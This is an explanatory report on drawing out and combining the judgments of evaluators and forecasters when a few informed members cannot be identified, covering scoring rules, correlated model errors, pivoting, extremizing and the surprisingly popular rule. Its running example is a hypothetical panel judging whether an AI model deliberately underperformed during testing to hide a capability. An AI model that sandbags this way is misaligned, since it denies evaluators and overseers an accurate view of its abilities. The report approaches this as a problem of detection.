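# Drawing out what a few evaluators or forecasters know when they cannot be told apart from the rest

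## What is the problem, and why can the informed members not simply be picked out?

Organisations that need a judgment on an uncertain question often ask several people and combine the answers. Central banks average economists' forecasts of inflation, juries vote, and researchers who test AI systems use some models to grade the work of others. Here, an evaluator is a person or an AI system that judges a claim, an answer or another AI system. A forecaster is an evaluator that judges a future event.

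The usual argument for combining answers is that individual errors cancel out. In 1906, 787 people at a country fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox, and their average came within a pound of the true weight, 1,198 pounds. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, attributes this accuracy to everyone having looked at the same animal and so having roughly the same information.

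On many questions, unlike the one about the ox, most people lack information that a few have. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they remembered it as a large and historic city. Those who said no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. They were an informed minority, meaning members of a group who hold relevant information that most of the group lacks. A larger crowd would not have changed the result, since most of the people added would also have lacked that fact. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec said the trouble in such cases is that many people know some pieces of evidence and only small groups know others, rather than noise.

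### A panel of one hundred evaluators

Suppose someone asks one hundred evaluators whether an AI model hid a capability during testing by deliberately performing worse than it could. Before looking at any particular session, they all put the probability that it did at 40%. This starting belief is their prior. It is based on shared information, meaning evidence that many or all of them have seen, such as the model's published test results.

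Some evaluators then come across a telling transcript, the record of a session in which the model appears to hold back on purpose. The transcript is a signal, meaning a piece of evidence that an evaluator has seen, and it is private information because only some members have it. If the answer is yes, it reaches 30% of the evaluators. If the answer is no it still reaches 5%, since an innocent model can produce a suspicious session by accident. Each evaluator now revises the prior by Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the evidence is under each answer:

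- With the transcript: (0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.15 = 80% for yes.
- Without it: (0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.28 / 0.85, or about 33% for yes.

The second figure is below 40% because not seeing the transcript is itself weak evidence for no.

The correct answer is yes. The thirty evaluators who have seen the transcript vote yes and the other seventy vote no, so the majority is wrong even though nobody has reasoned badly. The group as a whole has ample evidence, but the person asking can't use it. If the answer were no, about five members would have seen the transcript rather than thirty, so anyone who knew those rates and could count the sightings would be almost certain of yes, but the person asking knows neither the rates nor the count.

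The example assumes a common prior, meaning that all members start with the same beliefs, including beliefs about how likely each signal is in each state of the world. Here those beliefs include the 40%, the 30% and the 5%. Lipman (2003) notes in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that virtually all of game theory and information economics uses this assumption. It is demanding because, as Robert Aumann showed, two people with a common prior cannot go on holding different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge between them, yet real people do this all the time. Without a common prior, a report of 80% might reflect strong evidence or only a suspicious temperament.

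### Paying for honest probabilities

These beliefs are of use to the asker only if the evaluators report them truthfully. Where the outcome will eventually come to light, a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to. This is a payment for a probability, set once the outcome is known, that is highest on average for an honest report. Let *q* be the probability of yes that an evaluator reports, and let *y* be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, write the two best-known rules as rewards:

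- Brier: 1 − (*q* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic: log *q* if the answer is yes, log(1 − *q*) if it is no

Suppose an evaluator has seen the transcript and puts the probability at 80%. Under the Brier rule, an honest report scores an average of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. A report of 100% averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, and a report of 60% also averages 0.80. In general, the expected loss from misreporting is the square of the distance between the report and the belief. The logarithmic rule also rewards honesty, but it penalizes false certainty far more heavily, with an unlimited loss for someone who reports 100% and is wrong.

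*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Two public forecasting platforms use such rules today. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Sign conventions vary, and many authors, including Waghmare and Ziegel, write the rules as penalties, so lower scores are better.

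*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) also states the general result that, under a common prior, the member with more information expects the higher proper score. On the panel, an evaluator who always reported 40%, whether or not they had seen the transcript, would expect a Brier reward of 0.76. One who revises the prior based on whether they saw the transcript expects about 0.79.

Scoring rules have two limits. First, they need an outcome, and the asker may never learn whether a model hid a capability (how to pay evaluators without an outcome is a separate problem). Second, even if all hundred evaluators are truthful, the asker has thirty reports of 80% and seventy of 33%, and still has to decide how to combine them.

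### Why the informed members do not stand out

The simplest difficulty is that nobody knows who the informed members are. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, define an expert as someone whose signal comes from a more informative source. An expert in this sense need not have a particular job title, and may be an expert on only one question. The thirty evaluators who saw the transcript may be no cleverer or better trained than the other seventy.

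Even an asker who knows exactly who the experts are faces another difficulty, because each report mixes private with shared information. Satopää gives the example of two doctors who examine one patient. One reads only a scan and the other only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who had seen both results would put it somewhat above 90%. But if both doctors had read the same scan, the second opinion would add nothing and 90% would be right. The asker receives the same two numbers in either case. Likewise, a panel member's report of 80% could come from a prior of 40% and a strong transcript, or from a prior of 80% and no transcript. Any weight the asker gives a report applies to both the private and the shared information in it. An asker who had the underlying evidence could combine it directly, but, as *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single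 Judgment Problem* points out, that evidence is typically unobservable.

Finally, the informed members' errors may be correlated with everyone else's, to the degree that they are wrong on the same questions or in the same way. According to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, this error correlation often arises from shared information. Evaluators can also have the same blind spots for other reasons, such as similar training. When their errors are correlated, agreement between two evaluators is poor evidence that either is right, so the asker cannot use one to check the other.

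Language models' errors are strongly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

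*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports how shared errors affect a majority vote. On multiple-choice questions that several of its 15 models failed, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of items and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Lucky guesses inflate the last figure. Still, on about 8% of items the best model was wrong and another model was right, so always following the best model would have missed those answers. The paper concludes that no unsupervised rule (one that works without known answers) can recover what the models know collectively. That conclusion goes further than its figures, which concern majority voting.

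Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 settled Metaculus questions. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but this comes from other work and is only a rough comparison. The models are older ones, and part of the 0.77 comes from the measure. Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast, so even two models with unrelated forecasts would show correlated errors. The study by Kim and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because they considered only cases where both models were wrong and checked whether they were wrong in the same way.

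### Credentials, track records and stated confidence

Asking only qualified people does not solve the problem, because the informed can be a minority among them too. Prelec and colleagues had art professionals sort 90 twentieth-century works into price bands. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Everyone in the trade knows that expensive works are rare, and each voter took that into account. The vote therefore counted the same shared knowledge once per person, and the few who recognised a valuable work were outvoted.

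Track records are more useful where they exist. Martinie and colleagues point out that they are often unavailable, because collecting answers to enough comparable questions takes time and money or is impractical. A track record also measures general skill, so it cannot show which evaluators happened to see a particular transcript.

An AI model may also have seen the outcomes of past questions in its training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks. Without them, the Brier penalty of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 0.183 to 0.242, which suggests that its score on the full set overstated its forecasting ability. It is hard to say by how much, because the filter removed questions that all three models had answered correctly and with extreme confidence. Removing those would have worsened the models' scores even if nothing had leaked, and the human crowd's penalty also rose, from 0.084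 to 0.100.

Choosing evaluators by their record is also likely to make a panel less independent, since the more accurate models in the study by Kim and colleagues had more errors in common. It is also unsafe to use another model to compile the record. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the accuracy of weaker models was overstated because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

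The remaining option is to use people's confidence. On the Philadelphia question, people who answered yes and people who answered no were about equally sure, so weighting votes by confidence did not change the result. Weighting also fails for the hundred evaluators. The seventy who vote no are 67% sure and the thirty who vote yes are 80% sure, so the weighted score is 47 to 24 for no, the wrong answer. Another method is to choose the answer whose voters are more confident on average. On this panel that gives yes, which is correct.

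The rule fails on a second panel that has the same votes and stated probabilities but the opposite right answer. Suppose a hundred other evaluators start out about 61% confident that the answer is yes, and that 78% of them see the transcript if the answer is yes and 30% if it is no. The answer is no, so thirty evaluators see the transcript and move to 80%, and the other seventy move to 33%. Prelec and colleagues use a pair of cases built this way to prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if every respondent is honest and reasons perfectly.

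Letting the members talk may not solve the problem. Tausczik and Boons, in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, refer to a large body of research on small groups that found a shared information bias, in which members tend to discuss what they all already know and may never bring up what only one of them knows.

### What a method has to do

A method that works on the panel must draw out the information and combine the reports correctly, without a list of who saw what. To draw out the information, it must give the thirty evaluators who saw the transcript a reason to report what they believe and a way to indicate that their belief rests on more than the common starting point. To combine the reports, it must give what those thirty learned from the transcript its proper weight without counting the shared 40% a hundred times.

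To tell the two look-alike panels apart, the asker would need to know how common the transcript would be under each answer. The evaluators know this, but the asker does not, and more votes of the same kind would not reveal it. The asker could draw it out by having the evaluators predict each other's answers and looking for the answer that is more popular than the group expected, or by letting them trade on what they know. Neither method can supply evidence that no member has. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the evidence available to a group is incomplete or misleading, the answer that fits it best may still be wrong.

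## Why does averaging hide private information, and how can it be recovered?

Suppose a hundred forecasters have to estimate how often a bent coin lands heads. They all watch the same ten flips, and seven are heads. Each forecaster then flips the coin ten more times in private. The true rate is 40%, so the shared flips are misleading, while the private flips come up heads about 40% of the time across the group. Nobody has any other belief about the coin.

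Each forecaster now has two samples of equal size and weights them equally. Someone who got four heads in private reports 55%, halfway between 70% and 40%. Forecasters who got more or fewer heads report higher or lower figures, and the average report is also about 55%. But together the forecasters have seen 1,010 flips, and someone who saw them all would count about 407 heads and estimate 40.3%.

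Each forecaster reasoned correctly, since 55% is the best estimate from twenty flips with eleven heads. The error, known as the shared-information problem, comes from averaging. The ten shared flips are half of the evidence behind every report, so they have half the weight in the average, although they are only 1% of all the flips. Another thousand forecasters would add ten thousand new private flips, but they would also have seen the same seven shared heads, and the average would stay at 55%.

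Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, gives a formula for the error that remains in a large group's average:

(1 − *pw*)(*s* − *θ*)

Here *s* is the estimate from the shared evidence (70%), *θ* is the true value (40%), *w* is the weight a forecaster gives to private evidence (0.5), and *p* is the proportion of forecasters who have private evidence (1, since all of them do). The error is 0.5 × 30, or 15 points. The formula does not include the size of the group. When only some forecasters have private evidence, leaving out the rest would raise *p* to 1, but some error would remain because those with private evidence also use the shared evidence.

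### How much a larger group adds

With other coins, the shared flips will sometimes run too high and sometimes too low. Over many coins the problem therefore shows up as error correlation. Let *σ*² be the variance of each forecaster's error and *ρ* the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The average of *N* forecasters then has an error variance of *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. The average of *n* independent forecasters would have a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

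*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

In the coin example, the shared and the private flips contribute equally to each forecaster's error, so *ρ* is 0.5. Ten forecasters count as 10/5.5, or 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred count as 100/50.5, or about 2. This count, *n*, cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is 2, however large the group. Two independent forecasters with twenty flips each would have forty between them, so the average of the hundred forecasts is about as accurate as an estimate from forty flips, even though the group holds 1,010. The same limit applies to panels of language models, whose errors are strongly correlated.

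Averaging can still help. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) calls a crowd wise if a weighted combination of its judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one member picked at random. A simple average of the coin forecasters meets this standard if every member is equally likely to be picked, since two independent forecasters are better than one. But adding more forecasters helps little. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, going from ten forecasters to a hundred cuts the error variance by about 8%, compared with 90% if the errors were independent. Someone who tends to pick the better members may do better with one of them than with a simple average. The paper proves that some rule for combining the judgments, fixed in advance, would still beat that pick, but to find it the asker would need to know how the members' errors are related.

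### Why other averages and other weights do not help

Taking the median doesn't solve the problem. The typical forecaster gets four heads in private, so the median report is also 55%. Averaging the reports after dropping the highest and lowest still gives about 55%. Suppose the forecasters use their own information correctly, each has a finite amount of it, and they sometimes disagree. Satopää proves that a method can't then use all the information in their reports if its result always falls strictly between the lowest and highest whenever the reports differ.

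One of Satopää's examples uses a fair die to show why. Two people estimate the chance that the die shows an even number. The first can tell only whether it shows a 1, and the second only whether it shows a 6. If the die shows a 1, the first person reports 0% and the second reports 40%. The right answer is 0%, so any compromise between the two is too high.

Changing the weights on the reports does not help enough either, because each weight applies equally to a report's private and shared information. Satopää considers two experts who each have one private piece of information and share a third, with all three pieces independent. Each report, measured as a shift from the prior estimate, is the sum of the two pieces that expert knows. The ideal estimate would count each of the three pieces once. A simple average counts the shared piece once, because it is in both reports, but gives each private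 piece only half its proper weight.

The asker could give both reports more weight, but that would also raise the weight on the shared piece. If the three pieces are equally informative, Satopää's formula gives a best weight of two-thirds for each report, so each private piece counts for two-thirds and the shared piece for four-thirds. Overweighting the shared information is worthwhile because the private information would otherwise count for even less.

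On this basis Satopää disputes the usual explanation, that an average counts shared information too many times. In the coin example, the two explanations describe the same arithmetic. The 55% can be read as half of 70% plus half of 40%, which gives the shared flips too much weight. It can also be read as the shared 70% with a private shift of −15 points, in which case the shared part is right but the private shift is too small, since it should be about −30. Either way, one number from each person is not enough to recover the private information.

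### Pivoting

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, by Palley and Soll, proposes asking each forecaster for both an estimate and a meta-prediction, which is a prediction of what the other forecasters will answer (here, their average estimate). Palley and Soll use these two numbers to separate shared from private information, and then recombine the two kinds of information.

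A forecaster who got four heads in private reports 55%. This forecaster knows that everyone else saw the seven shared heads, and guesses that 55% of the others' private flips were heads, because 55% is the forecaster's own estimate for the coin. The forecaster therefore expects the others to report 62.5% on average, halfway between 70% and 55%. Other forecasters' meta-predictions are higher or lower, but they also average 62.5%.

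The asker now has two averages and can work backwards from them:

- Average meta-prediction: 62.5 = half of the shared estimate + half of 55. The shared estimate is therefore 70.
- Average estimate: 55 = half of 70 + half of the private average. The private average is therefore 40, the true rate.

Let *F* be the average estimate and *G* the average meta-prediction. The two steps combine into one formula, *F* + (*F* − *G*)/*w*, which here gives 55 − 7.5/0.5, or 40%. Moving the average estimate away from the average meta-prediction in this way is called pivoting. It corrects in the right direction because the average meta-prediction lies between the average estimate and the shared information, so moving away from the meta-prediction also means moving away from what everyone already knew.

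The full correction depends on *w*, and the asker may not know how much private evidence the forecasters have. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot does not require *w*. It moves the average by the gap between *F* and *G*, to 2*F* − *G*, which here is 47.5% and removes half of the 15-point error. Since *w* cannot be greater than 1, the right correction is never smaller than the gap, so the minimal pivot does not overshoot if the forecasters reason as the model assumes.

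Pivoting also distinguishes the two panels, each of a hundred evaluators, that judged whether an AI model had hidden a capability. On both panels, thirty evaluators put the probability at 80% and seventy at 33%, for an average of 47%. On the panel where few people were likely to see the telling transcript, the average meta-prediction would be about 41%, so the minimal pivot raises the estimate to 53%. On the panel where many were likely to see it, the average meta-prediction would be about 58%, so the minimal pivot lowers the estimate to 36%. Both adjustments are in the right direction, but 53% is only slightly above even odds for a group with such strong evidence.

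### When only some forecasters have extra evidence

So far every coin forecaster has had private flips. Now suppose that seventy of the hundred see only the shared flips and report 70%, while the other thirty each flip the coin ten more times alone and report 55% on average. Palley and Soll call this arrangement nested-symmetric. In their nested arrangement, the informed members all have the same extra evidence. Here, the thirty would all watch the same ten extra flips, see four heads, and report 55%.

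| | All have their own extra flips | 30 have their own extra flips | 30 share one extra set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 55% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Average meta-prediction | 62.5% | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Minimal pivot | 47.5% | 61.7% | 62.4% |
| Full correction | 40% | 40% | 55% |

When thirty forecasters have their own flips, the asker has to divide the gap by *pw*, which is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and this multiplies the gap by almost seven. The minimal pivot moves the estimate far less, because an informed minority has only a small effect on either average.

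When the thirty share one extra set of flips, the right divisor is *p* alone, and the full correction reaches only 55%, which the informed members had already reported. No method could get to 40%, because the whole group has seen only twenty different flips, eleven of them heads.

The two nested columns have the same average estimate and almost the same average meta-prediction, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether the informed members have thirty sources or one. The spread of their answers would be a clue, since people with a single source should all give the same answer, except that real people make mistakes and so differ even when they have the same evidence.

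### How far to move the average

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues that the minimal pivot moves the average too little and proposes moving it by twice the gap, to 3*F* − 2*G*. In the original coin example, this neutral pivot gives 165 − 125, or exactly 40%. In the two nested examples, it gives 57.9% when the thirty each have their own flips and 59.2% when they share one set.

The case for a factor of two follows from the size of the gap. In a large group whose informed members have their own evidence, *F* − *G* equals *pw*(1 − *pw*)(*θ* − *s*). Moving the average by *k* times the gap therefore leaves an error of

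(1 − *pw*)(1 − *k* × *pw*)(*s* − *θ*)

The simple average's error is the same product without the middle factor, so pivoting cannot do worse than the average if that factor stays between −1 and 1. Since *pw* is never more than 1, the factor stays in that range for every possible group if *k* is at most 2, but falls outside it for some groups if *k* is larger. Rilling describes the neutral pivot as the strongest correction of its kind that can do no harm, and proves this for large groups.

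The neutral pivot overshoots when *pw* is above one half, which requires that most forecasters have private evidence and that it is stronger than the evidence they share. In the original example, *pw* is exactly one half. If each forecaster had thirty private flips instead of ten, *w* would be 0.75, the average estimate 47.5% and the average meta-prediction 53.1%. The minimal pivot would then give 41.9%, and the neutral pivot would overshoot the true 40% to give 36.3%. The neutral pivot would still be closer than the simple average, but the minimal pivot would be closest. The minimal pivot is more accurate than the neutral pivot whenever *pw* is above two-thirds.

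Rilling puts the chance that the neutral pivot beats the minimal one at about 94%. This figure treats every value of *p* and *w* as equally likely, which expresses complete ignorance about the group and is not a finding about real groups. If the asker has reason to think that only a few members are informed, the case for the neutral pivot is stronger than 94% suggests, because *pw* is then small and even the neutral pivot, the stronger correction, corrects far too little.

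Neither guarantee holds for a small group, because pivoting magnifies random errors. Suppose every estimate and every meta-prediction has an independent random error of about 10 points. With five forecasters, these errors alone produce a typical error of 4.5 points in the simple average and 16 points in the neutral pivot. With a hundred forecasters, the figures are 1 and 3.6. When Rilling drew groups of different sizes from real data, the neutral pivot did poorly in groups of about five and improved quickly as the groups grew.

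### Tests on people

*Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) reports three experiments, one in a controlled setting and two on real-world quantities. The minimal pivot significantly outperformed the simple average overall. Palley and Soll's coin experiments use the same design as the example above. Participants saw sample flips of a biased coin, some of them shared, then estimated its rate of heads and guessed the average estimate of the others. These experiments covered all three arrangements of private evidence. In another experiment, 49 people estimated the prices of ten groceries from pictures.

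Rilling re-analysed these data. The table gives the typical error of each method (the root mean squared error), in percentage points for the coins.

| Task | Questions | Simple average | Median | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, all have their own extra flips | 72 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some have their own extra flips | 24 | 12.8 | 14.5 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
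| Coins, some share one extra set | 24 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Grocery prices | 10 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 7.8 |

Pivoting worked best when everyone had private flips, reducing the error by 29%. When only some people had them, the minimal pivot reduced the error by 16% and the neutral pivot by 27%, which is consistent with a minority's information needing the stronger correction. The median did worse than the mean in the second case, probably because it nearly ignores a minority.

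The results are weakest where the informed members shared one extra set of flips. Both pivots cut the error by about 8%, and this improvement over the simple average was not statistically significant even at a lenient 10% threshold. A better choice of strength would hardly have helped, since even the best multiple of the gap, which Rilling calculated in hindsight, would have lowered the error only to 8.4.

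In all, Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets, including trivia questions, calorie estimates and college basketball results. The neutral pivot had a lower error than the simple average on all of them, though the difference was not significant on two. The best multiple in hindsight was above 2 on nine of the twelve, and almost 8 for the groceries. This may be because private information was scarce, or because people assume others think as they do and give meta-predictions too close to their own estimates, which would make the gap too small.

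Real forecasters also depart from the model. In Palley and Soll's first study, which used 72 coins, both estimates and meta-predictions tended towards 50%. Palley and Soll suspect that some participants started out believing that coins are fair. The minimal pivot helped most with coins whose true rate was near 50% and least with those near 0% or 100%.

### Extremizing

An older correction, called extremizing, needs no meta-predictions. It moves the average probability further from 50%, often by raising the odds to a power. For example, squaring the odds turns 80%, or 4 to 1, into 94%, or 16 to 1.

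Averages of well-founded forecasts tend to be underconfident. For the two doctors who read different tests, for example, the average of 90% is too low. Satopää proves that a weighted average of forecasts that use their information correctly stays, in expectation, too close to the prior estimate. The Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of forecasts of political and economic events, got significantly lower squared errors by pushing its averages away from 50%.

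Extremizing fails in both the coin example and the first panel of evaluators. The coin forecasters' average of 55% is above one half, so squaring the odds raises it to 60%, further from the true 40%. The evaluators' average of 47% falls to 44%, although the answer is yes. The method assumes that forecasters started from about 50%, so that any departure from 50% reflects what they have learned. The coin forecasters started from the shared 70%, and their private evidence lowered their average to 55%.

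In *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, Peker and Wilkening (2025) identify this danger for any group that shares a biased prior. Their procedure first estimates that prior from each forecaster's belief about the average forecast. With such an estimate, an asker could push the coin average away from 70% instead of 50%, which would lower it. Pivoting similarly moves the average away from the shared information. But extremizing helps most when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, where the minimal pivot helped least in Palley and Soll's study.

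### Paying forecasters for the accuracy of the group

Peker's alternative keeps the simple average but pays every forecaster for its accuracy. An ordinary scoring rule rewards honest estimates, and those produce the biased average. Under Peker's rule, forecasters with private evidence have a reason to exaggerate it, to make up for the shared evidence in everyone else's reports. Peker calls this self-extremization.

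Suppose ten coin forecasters, each with private flips, are paid this way. Peker's model has an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no forecaster gains by abandoning alone, in which each forecaster gives their private flips a weight of 10/11 and the shared flips 1/11. If the private flips again come up heads 40% of the time, the average forecast is 42.7%, exactly what someone would estimate from all 110 flips. But the model has infinitely many equilibria, and the forecasters would have to settle on the same one without talking.

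Peker avoided that difficulty in the experiments by putting only one expert in each group. In the first study, 321 students in the United States predicted how many heads would come up in 100 flips of a biased coin. Each saw ten shared flips and ten private ones, as in the example. Some were paid for their own accuracy, and the rest for the accuracy of their group's average. These groups had 5, 10 or 30 members, and all except the student were computer programs that repeated the shared result.

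An expert in a group of five who saw six shared heads and seven private ones would honestly estimate 65. If the other four report 60, the expert has to report 85 to bring the group average to 65. Participants exaggerated in this direction, but far too little. Compared with those paid for their own accuracy, they shifted their reports towards the private evidence by 4.5 points in groups of 5, 6.5 in groups of 10 and 3.8 in groups of 30. The differences between group sizes were not significant. Only a few people exaggerated consistently.

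The second study used human non-experts, nine to each expert, and the experts shifted their reports by 3.4 points. Peker also tried a contest in which ten experts competed for a single £18 prize. In theory this gives people a reason to stand out, because those who tie must split the prize, but ties are rare among ten people and the contest had no measurable effect. Peker set the prize so that contestants would earn as much on average as experts paid for group accuracy would if they exaggerated by the right amount. Those experts earned £1.27 on average, against £1.78 in the contest, which also suggests that they exaggerated too little.

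These results show that people understand the problem when it is explained to them, but they suggest little gain in accuracy. One expert's shift of 6.5 points moves the average of a group of ten by only 0.65 points. The range of possible reports also limits how far an expert can move the average. In the original coin example, if nine others report 70%, the expert would have to report −80% to bring the average down to 55%. The lowest possible report, 0%, brings it down only to 63%.

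### What each method needs to know

| Method | Forecasters report | The asker must know | Forecasters must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pivoting | Estimate and meta-prediction | How many members are informed, how strong their evidence is and whether it is the same evidence | How common and how strong private evidence is |
| Minimal or neutral pivot | Estimate and meta-prediction | Nothing about who is informed | How common and how strong private evidence is |
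| Extremizing | Estimate | How hard to push, and that the shared starting point is near 50% | Only their own evidence |
| Reward for group accuracy | Estimate | The outcome, in order to pay | What the other members are likely to report |

With the simpler pivots, the asker doesn't need to know the group's make-up, but the forecasters still need some idea of it. Someone who has never considered what others might know will probably give the same figure for both questions. If everyone does this, the gap is zero and pivoting returns the simple average.

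Pivoting is also easier to manipulate than averaging. If one of a hundred forecasters raises their estimate by 20 points, the simple average rises by 0.2 points. If that forecaster also lowers their meta-prediction by 20 points, the minimal pivot rises by 0.6 points and the neutral pivot by a full point. A scoring rule can discourage false meta-predictions as soon as everyone has reported, because the group's average estimate is then known, but rewarding honest estimates still requires knowing the outcome.

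## Can predictions of other people's answers reveal a correct minority?

To use meta-predictions on a yes-or-no question, an asker has each member of the group vote and predict what percentage of the group will vote yes. The asker then picks the surprisingly popular answer, the one that members give more often than the group predicted. Prelec and colleagues proposed this rule in 2017 and designed it for single questions, so the asker doesn't need track records or a set of similar questions.

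On the panel of one hundred evaluators, thirty have seen the transcript and vote yes, which is correct, and seventy vote no. Each evaluator knows that the transcript reaches 30% of the panel if the answer is yes and 5% if it is no, and predicts the vote accordingly:

- With the transcript (80% sure of yes): 0.80 × 30 + 0.20 × 5 = 25% will vote yes.
- Without it (33% sure of yes): 0.33 × 30 + 0.67 × 5 = about 13% will vote yes.

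The average prediction is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 13, or about 17%. Since 30% vote yes, yes is more popular than the group predicted, and the rule picks yes even though most members voted no.

The second panel has the same votes and the same stated probabilities, but the correct answer is no. In this panel, the transcript reaches 78% of members if the answer is yes and 30% if it is no. Members who have seen it predict that 68% will vote yes, the others predict 46%, and the average prediction is about 53%. The thirty yes votes are now fewer than predicted, so the rule picks no.

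### Why the rule works

Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always finds the correct answer when the group is very large, its members reason perfectly, and their combined evidence settles the question. The proof for two possible answers has three steps.

The first step shows that yes votes are more common when yes is correct than when it is not. Members who vote yes put a higher probability on yes than members who vote no. Averaged over all the evidence a member might see, these probabilities must equal the prior, so the average among yes voters is above the prior. Evidence can raise the probability of yes only if it turns up more often when yes is correct. On the first panel, the transcript raises the probability from 40% to 80%, and the share of yes votes is 30% if the answer is yes and 5% if it is no.

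No member knows which answer is correct, so each predicts the vote share by averaging the two possible shares, giving more weight to the one that goes with the answer they think is more likely. Every prediction on the first panel therefore lies between 5% and 30%.

But the actual vote share is always at one end of this range. If the answer is yes, the share is 30%, and the average prediction must be lower unless every member is already certain. If the answer is no, the share is 5%, and the average prediction must be higher. In both cases, the correct answer gets more votes than predicted. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states the result as an ordering, which for the first panel is 5 < 13 < 25 < 30.

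The proof only requires that a vote for yes be more likely when yes is correct than when it is not, so the majority can be wrong. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, contrast this condition with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

The rule can also be seen as a way to find the right threshold for the yes vote. On the first panel, someone who knew only the shared evidence would expect 15% of members to vote yes (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%). If the members reason as the theorem assumes, the rule picks yes whenever the yes vote is above 15%. On the second panel, the threshold is about 59%. The asker doesn't know either threshold, but the meta-predictions supply it.

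A small group can miss the threshold by chance. Suppose the asker has only ten evaluators from the first panel, so two yes votes are enough for the rule to return yes. If the answer is yes, there is an 85% chance that at least two of the ten have seen the transcript, while a majority vote has only about a 5% chance of being right. If the answer is no, the rule is right 91% of the time.

The rule also needs some disagreement in the votes. Suppose the transcript were much weaker evidence, reaching 7% of the panel if the answer is yes and 5% if it is no. Those who saw it would raise their probability of yes only from 40% to 48%, so everyone would vote no and the asker would learn nothing from the votes. Prelec and colleagues' proof allows for a different voting instruction, such as "vote yes if you put the probability above 40%". Those who saw the transcript would then vote yes again, but the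 two vote shares would be so close that the asker would need a very large group to tell them apart.

### When the uninformed have heard rumours

Now suppose that the seventy evaluators who haven't seen the transcript have heard others mention it. They still vote no because they think it's more likely, but they believe the transcript has circulated widely and predict that 40% will vote yes. The average prediction becomes 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 40 = 35.5%. Only 30% actually vote yes, which is less than predicted, so the rule picks no, the wrong answer.

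This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that every member knows how the votes would fall under each answer. Someone who knew that the yes vote would be either 5% or 30% could not predict 40%, because no average of those two figures is above 30%. The rumour therefore makes the second step of the proof fail. It also violates the common prior assumption, since the two camps now have different beliefs about how far the transcript has spread.

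The rule still picks yes when the mistakes are smaller, as long as the seventy predict less than about 32% on average, compared with the correct prediction of 13%. Independent mistakes in both directions would largely cancel out, so the main danger is a mistake that many members share.

Rearranged, the rule multiplies the size of each camp by the percentage of votes that its members expect to go against them, and the camp with the larger product wins. On the original panel, the yes camp has 30 × 75 = 2,250 and the no camp has 70 × 13 = 910, so yes wins. The rumour raises the no camp's product to 70 × 40 = 2,800, so no wins. A correct minority can win only if its members know that they are outnumbered and the majority expects little dissent. Both conditions held on the Philadelphia question, where people who wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital expected almost everyone to agree, and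 those who correctly said no expected to be in the minority.

The rule won't pick an informed minority's answer if the minority doesn't realise how rare its information is. If the thirty evaluators assumed that most others had also seen the transcript and predicted a 70% "yes" vote, their product would fall to 900 and the rule would pick "no".

People tend to expect others to answer as they do. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Willing students predicted that 61% of other students would agree, and unwilling students predicted 30%. Some of this is reasonable, because a person's own answer is a sample of one from the population. The theorem relies on this effect, since the evaluators who saw the transcript predict 25% and the others 13%. The rule fails only when members give their own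 answers too much weight.

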